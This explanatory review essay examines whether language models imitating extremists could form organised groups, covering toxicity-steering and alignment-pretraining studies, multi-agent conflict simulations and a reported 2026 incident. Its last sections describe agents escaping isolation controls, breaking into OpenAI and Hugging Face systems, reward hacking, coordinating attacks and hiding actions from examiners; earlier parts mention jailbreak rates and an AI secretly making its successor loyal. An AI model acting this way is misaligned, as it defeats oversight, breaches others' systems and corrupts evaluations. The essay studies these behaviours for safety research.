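A feature's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. When two features overlap, weakening one also disturbs the other. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least 0.43. Li and colleagues trained such networks on data in which some features were rare, and found that adding more examples made those features less entangled.

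They then tested whether this makes toxicity easier to control in language models. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five points, training each model twice. They reduced toxicity either by instructing the model in writing to be respectful or by steering its activations away from the direction for toxicity. The table gives the ToxiGen scores, with each model's error in predicting ordinary web text in parentheses.

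| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did much less damage to general predictions. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity but damaged its predictions more than the clean model's. The benefit of adding 4chan posts was greatest when they made up about 10 per cent of the training data, and shrank at higher shares.

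Standard post-training gave mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning on good answers, the model with 10 per cent 4chan posts scored only slightly lower than the clean model, 37.6 against 39.3. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the gap was larger, 27.5 against 38.9. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated jailbreaks. Without steering, about 80 per cent worked on either model. With strong steering, 38.5 per cent worked on the model with 4chan posts and 46 per cent on the clean one, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

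The experiment is a good reason for developers not to assume that less toxic data always makes a model safer, but it is weaker as advice about extremist text. Ten per cent is about 200 times the estimated share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma, though one figure is a share of tokens and the other a share of documents. The scoring tool also measures toxic language, and Pell could recruit a man without writing a sentence that such a tool would mark as toxic.

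A clearer internal representation could also make a trait easier to strengthen. Li and colleagues tested only whether they could reduce toxicity, but persona vectors can strengthen a trait as well as weaken it, and the same may be true of the toxicity representation. If so, the training data that helps a developer keep a hateful character out of ordinary answers would also help someone with access to the weights bring that character out.

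### Adding text about better conduct

Developers can also keep the harmful text in the training data and add examples of good behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about AI systems. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about dangerous AI might behave dangerously when told it is an AI, and that stories about trustworthy AI might have the opposite effect.

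The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, replacing 9.3 per cent of the main training data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, amounting to about 1 per cent of the data. One model's documents showed AI systems facing a difficult choice and acting harmfully, while the other's showed them acting well.

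The researchers then gave the models short scenarios in which an AI must choose between a harmful and a harmless action. In one, it is designing its own successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training.

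| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations that the added documents had not covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect random choice more than a preference for harm. The harmful documents also made no difference to the answers to the second set of questions.

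Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices, which suggests that filtering can change dispositions in some cases. AI has its own vocabulary, so a word list can find most of the documents that discuss it. A developer could use the same method to remove every document that names a particular armed group, and the model might then know nothing about that group. But it would still learn about manipulation and hatred from the remaining text.

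Post-training reduced the differences between the models without eliminating them. All four received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary text then chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time, which narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25. The model trained with documents about harmful AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may have made it easier to correct in post-training, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. But some models that received the harmful documents only late in pre-training remained worse after post-training.

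The good examples worked almost as well when added near the end of base training. A model that received them throughout pre-training chose the harmful action 13 per cent of the time after post-training. Another model received about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of its base training, and chose the harmful action 15 per cent of the time. Developers could therefore add such text to an existing base model without starting again. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points.

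In the scenarios, the model chose between two given answers and did not have to act on its choice. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would remain in a commercial assistant.

Their questions concern what an AI assistant does by default, the last of the four grades of emulation. The added documents improve the network's picture of how AI systems behave, but they contain nothing about recruiters, so there is no reason to expect them to make a model worse at voicing Pell on request. Tice and colleagues also tested whether the documents would protect the default character from later emergent misalignment, and found no benefit.

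## From single characters to an organised group

The experiments described so far mostly test one character at a time. The sixth premise of the strong claim is that individual characters can together behave as a group. Even a perfect imitation of Pell would not establish this premise, because obeying an order or betraying comrades requires other people.

### What an armed group has that Pell lacks

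Members of the Ostrel Front regard themselves as one people with a common enemy, and any of them would hide a fellow member he had never met. They also have roles. The commander gives orders, fundraisers collect money, and a fighter may carry out an order he thinks foolish because he could lose his standing or his life if he refused. If a member goes to the police, the Front punishes him, partly to warn the others. The Front keeps secrets from its members as well as outsiders. Nobody has told Pell where the weapons are, so he can't reveal their location.

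Other features take time to appear. The Front may escalate, answering a raid with a bombing. The army then retaliates, and members find the next bombing easier to justify. The Front may also split if some members want a ceasefire and others call them traitors. The captured al-Qa'ida papers record quarrels and rival factions inside a real group.

### A story about a group and a group of agents

A single model can write the interactions of a whole group as a story. The same network writes both the order and the reply, with the whole story in its context. If the treasurer has hidden a loss, that fact is in the context when the model writes the commander's next line, so the loss stays secret only as long as the model keeps writing the commander as unaware of it. A fighter in the story obeys if obedience is a likely continuation of the text, and refusing has no consequences for any real person.

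When a separate agent plays each member, each agent has its own context. If the agent playing the treasurer doesn't report a loss, the agent playing the commander can't know about it. Messages can get lost, agents can refuse orders, and together the agents may produce something that no single agent would have written. They could therefore fail to work as a group even if every character were convincing.

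Most experiments fall between these two cases. Researchers run separate agents but write some of the group's behaviour into the instructions or the rules of the simulation. If they tell every member to obey the commander, and the members obey, they have learned only that the model follows instructions. To judge whether the agents have formed a group, we need to know which behaviour came from the agents themselves.

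A model can show one ingredient of group behaviour, favouring one's own side, even when it plays a person alone. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave base models long life stories and had them divide money with supporters of their own American political party or of the rival one. In one study of real people, Democrats gave their own side 0.66 more than the other side, and Republicans gave 0.65 more. With life stories, Qwen 2.5 72B produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73. Given only a list of facts such as age, income and party, it produced gaps of 1.66 and 0.26. A long life story can evidently make a model favour its own side about as much as real people do. But each persona made its choice alone, so no group formed.

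### Threat and hostility in a virtual town

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to group hostility. The researchers placed 25 agents in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them at random into Group A and Group B, labels with no history behind them. Each agent had its own personality and job, planned its own time and talked to anyone it met.

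They then separately varied material threats to safety and resources, which they call realistic, and symbolic threats to values and traditions. Throughout each run, they inserted statements into every agent's perceptions and memory, for example that it strongly felt physically threatened by the other group. When a threat was meant to be absent, the statements denied it. They ran each of the four combinations ten times and used another language model to classify which actions were hostile.

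Material threat increased hostility more than symbolic threat did. If we read the estimates as the effect of switching each threat on, material threat alone raised the hourly rate of hostile acts by about 39 per cent and symbolic threat alone by about 17 per cent. Both together raised it by about 40 per cent, so symbolic threat added almost nothing when material threat was already present.

Abdurahman and colleagues also conclude that symbolic threat leads to hostility only through ingroup bias, a preference for one's own group, whereas material threat also does so directly. They estimate the direct effect at about zero for symbolic threat and 0.17 for material threat. But the 95 per cent interval for symbolic threat runs from −0.21 to 0.21, which includes 0.17, so the data are too imprecise to show that the direct effects differ.

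Hostility in the town did not escalate as we would expect with an armed group. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, even though the inserted statements kept the threat at full strength. Hateful talk in one hour did not predict more hostile acts in the next, and peaceful contact between the groups was followed by less hostility. The study's design may have prevented escalation. In a real conflict, each attack makes the other side feel more threatened, but here the researchers fixed the feeling of threat in advance, so an attack could do little to increase it.

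In a further 160 runs, the researchers varied whether one group was four times as large as the other and whether the groups lived in separate neighbourhoods. Separation reduced hostility in the town overall, but when the groups were both separate and unequal in size, the majority accounted for most of the remaining hostility. Nobody had written this pattern into the instructions, and the agents had not been told which group was larger. The pattern is better evidence of group behaviour than the response to threat, though the differences between individual majority and minority agents were not statistically significant.

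Abdurahman and colleagues also used the averaging method that produces persona vectors to find separate directions for material threat, symbolic threat and hostility in the network's internal states. When they pushed the activations towards hostility, the hostility of the model's responses to members of the other group rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Pushing towards either threat had a much smaller but measurable effect.

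These tests support a causal link between threat and hostility inside the model. They do not explain why material threat mattered more in the town, because symbolic threat had the larger effect in this test (0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for material threat). Statements about symbolic threat also matched the hostility direction more closely than statements about material threat did.

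The results also depend on the choice of model. In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either refused to produce hostility between the groups or suppressed it completely, so the researchers chose Mistral Small, which has fewer restrictions.

### Five extremists among 104 agents

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, studied how a population responds when a few members never change their minds. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who found persona vectors.) Their system, EXAM, connects 104 agents in a network, each with about six neighbours. In the main experiment, five agents were fanatical supporters of an outsider election candidate, and the other 99 had ordinary personas.

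All the agents rated their willingness to do six things, such as voting or sharing an unverified claim of fraud, on a scale from 1 to 7. The extremists' instructions fixed their answers at 7 for five of these and at 1 for the sixth, and told them to be loud and recruit others. The table shows how far the whole population's average moved towards the extremists' answers.

| Model | After the first round | At the end |
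|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 |

The average could have moved by at most about 4.1 points from the starting answers, and in the first three populations it moved by roughly 70 per cent of that. The five extremists' own answers account for only 0.2 points of the shift.

The Claude agents moved almost as far in the first round and then largely moved back. Chen and colleagues found no refusals in any of the runs, so the agents didn't move back because the model declined to take part. After each round, the ordinary agents wrote a diary entry that became part of their context for the next round. Claude's agents may have become more critical as they reflected on what they had heard, but the experiment didn't test this.

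Because the instructions fixed the extremists' position, the study measures how other agents respond to extremists. It can't show whether extremism would arise among agents that weren't told to be extreme. It also doesn't show ordinary agents joining a radical movement. An agent whose rating of its willingness to support one rose from 3 to 6 took on no role in the movement and had no orders to follow.

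The simulation's rules may explain some of the results. In a financial crisis scenario, one extremist shifted opinion by 2.80 points and ten extremists shifted it by 2.83. Under the default rule as described, any agent that the extremists' message reaches can pass it on to its neighbours, whether or not it agrees. In a network this small, a message from one agent would soon reach everybody, so the similar shifts may not mean that a lone extremist is as influential as an organised cell.

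The rule also mattered in a scenario about an epidemic. Moving the five extremists from random positions to the best-connected ones made no real difference under the default rule. But under another rule, in which agents eventually stop spreading the message, the same move increased the shift from 3.15 to 3.66.

Another weakness is that, for the opinion scenarios, Chen and colleagues measured change from a survey taken before the agents interacted. They did not run the same number of rounds without extremists, so some of the shift could come from repeated questioning or from the agents' reflections on a crisis.

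They did run such a comparison for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do well if both cooperate, but either can gain more by exploiting the other. Five agents that never cooperated reduced the cooperation rate among GPT-5.5 agents from 95 to 83 per cent. The five agents' own refusals account for more than a third of this fall. In the published examples, ordinary agents mostly stopped cooperating with the particular opponent that had exploited them. This is sensible self-protection and doesn't mean they had adopted the extremists' outlook.

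### Whether such societies resemble human ones

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives six conditions that a simulation should meet before researchers treat it as evidence about human groups. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other and remember what happened. Their instructions should not determine the result in advance, and the agents should not be able to tell what the experiment is about. Researchers should compare the outcome with data from real people, not just with a theory. An audit of 576 simulations found that 91 per cent broke at least one of these conditions.

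The paper also repeats five earlier experiments with the faults corrected. In one, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed a fake news story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Another experiment tested whether agents form the stable alliances that a well-known theory predicts. They did so 61 per cent of the time when given a list of friendships and enmities, but 34 per cent of the time when they had to work out the relationships from conversation. The paper says that reported effects often vanish or reverse, but these two shrank by about 40 per cent, and an experiment on the growth of social networks gave much the same result after correction.

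In the original version of the alliance experiment, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning, which suggests that they were applying textbook knowledge. In the corrected version, an agent whose two friends were enemies usually noticed the conflict but stayed friends with both. An armed group like the Front would probably make a member in that position choose a side.

The two simulations of conflict meet some of the six conditions, since both gave agents different personas and memories and let them affect one another. *The PIMMUR Principles* also allows researchers to programme a trait if they want to study its effects. EXAM can therefore fix its extremists' views, provided that nobody cites it as evidence that agents become extremists by themselves.

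The threats in Abdurahman and colleagues' study are harder to classify. Programming them is legitimate because they are the factor under study, but the threat statements tell agents how they feel as well as what has happened to them. The paper makes a similar distinction between showing agents a misleading number and telling them to pay attention to it. A cleaner test would tell agents that Group B had taken half the town's water and let them decide whether to be afraid.

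Agents may also recognise what researchers are looking for. In the audit, six recent models identified the purpose of a simulation from its instructions 65 per cent of the time. A town with a Group A, a Group B and statements about threatened traditions looks much like a psychology experiment, and the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most famous games in social science. But the models in the audit were asked to guess the purpose, and an agent that could guess correctly when asked might never think about it during the simulation.

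All the agents in each run also used the same model. Their personas differed, but a message that persuades one copy of a model may well persuade the rest. Three of the four populations in EXAM made nearly all of their shift in a single round, as we would expect from 99 similar readers. Among 99 people, some would dislike the speaker and some wouldn't be listening, so the shift would probably be more gradual.

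Both studies are weakest in their comparison with real people. Neither compared its main result with the record of an actual armed group. Abdurahman and colleagues did check that their agents showed hiring biases similar to those found in human research, and they suggest comparing future simulations with field data from matching conflicts. Chen and colleagues warn against reading their study as direct evidence about human societies.

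### Whether agents feel pressure from their peers

One argument is that language models lack a main cause of collective violence. Many people who take part in atrocities go along because their friends do, or because their families would suffer if they refused, not because they are cruel by nature. A language model has no friends or family, so on this argument it faces no such pressure.

Other agents can influence a model as a peer group would, at least by leading it to change its answers. In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, a model answered a multiple-choice question, learned how many other agents had chosen each answer, and could then change its own, which models often did. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the experiment with a round-table discussion in place of the list of votes. The odds that a model would change its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original version as in the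 discussion, and in some versions of the discussion the effect disappeared.

Agents therefore do conform to each other, but less than the original design suggested, at least when they have to infer each other's views from what they say. EXAM also shows that agents respond to others, although the pressure there came from a small, insistent minority rather than a majority.

These experiments address only part of the argument. People conform mainly because they think others may know better or because they fear the consequences of standing out. A model that changes its answer to a quiz question may only be treating the other answers as evidence. A fighter who thinks an order is wrong but obeys because deserters get shot is acting out of fear. To test for that, researchers would have to give the group some control over things the agent wants, such as tools, information or a place on the team,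 and see whether the agent acts against its own judgement to avoid losing them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of agents organised themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

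The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a larger group than the Ostrel Front.

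The trouble usually began when agents received impossible tasks by mistake. Unable to succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and they noticed that other agents were installing software packages from the same internal store. One agent then used the store to set up the main message board. Many agents that found the board reacted with excitement, and one wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning. The agents soon moved from asking each other for help to running joint projects, some with hundreds of participants.

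The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent took over as coordinator from the agent that had set up the board, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Some of these agents passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming a task, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop.

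METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer that would mark their work operated. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of what they had done and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Stealing answers seems to have been a secondary motive.

They also tried to hide what they had done from an examiner, as the Front keeps secrets from the police. METR found that some agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the records it assessed, always on a small scale.

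At least one agent stayed out because another agent's activity looked malicious. METR's main findings concern communication, joint projects and concealment, and do not include agents punishing members who refused or splitting into rival factions. The agents also had no enemy of the kind extremist groups have. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it had useful information, and showed no sign of regarding its staff as a hostile group.

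METR's report supports only limited conclusions. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR states that the report discloses any important removals. Still, a central objection to the simulations does not apply to this incident, because nobody had told the agents involved to form a group.

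### Imitating people or pursuing a score

OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* lists some patterns the company identified, including persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. A reader who commented on a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, written by one of the investigators, similarly argued that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that talking to other agents and hiding information helped it do so.

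The history of the message board supports this explanation. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other notes during training runs in May, when one of them needed a file it couldn't reach. The research model behind most of the July activity had been in training while agents could use that earlier board. If notes from other agents sometimes helped it succeed, reinforcement learning could have taught it to look for them, whether or not any human group had ever worked that way.

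But the agents also behaved in ways that look human. They talked about a collective, appointed a coordinator and warned newcomers away from information that might get them disqualified. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might teach the others something. We wouldn't expect this from an agent that cared only about its own score.

The self-sacrifice is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the agents that took these risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. They may also have hoped the group would find a way to hide their earlier cheating. A coordinator and a signal for "stop" are useful to any large team, so agents could have arrived at them without copying a particular kind of human organisation.

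Both explanations could be partly true. The goal of a passing score could have come from training, and the methods for reaching it from the many descriptions of teamwork in human text. In that case, the agents would have copied the organisation of a human group without its loyalties or beliefs. A militant group organised the same way might have very different reasons for staying together.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving similar agents a message board and tasks that each could easily solve alone. Agents that pursued only a score would be unlikely to organise, because they would gain little from it, but agents that imitated human groups might still choose leaders and take sides. Researchers could also compare versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning in the same situation. If only the later version organised, training on rewards would be the more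 likely cause, although the earlier version might also fail to organise because it was less capable.

Behaviour that doesn't improve the score would be especially informative. The Front might punish a traitor years after he stopped being a threat, or split over the wording of an oath. If agents did such things even when it lowered their scores, their behaviour would be hard to explain as score-seeking. Researchers could also change the kind of human group that the context suggests, for example by describing the agents as members of a trade union in one run and of a secret society in another. If the agents were imitating people, their organisation should change with the description, even though the task and the scoring stayed the same.
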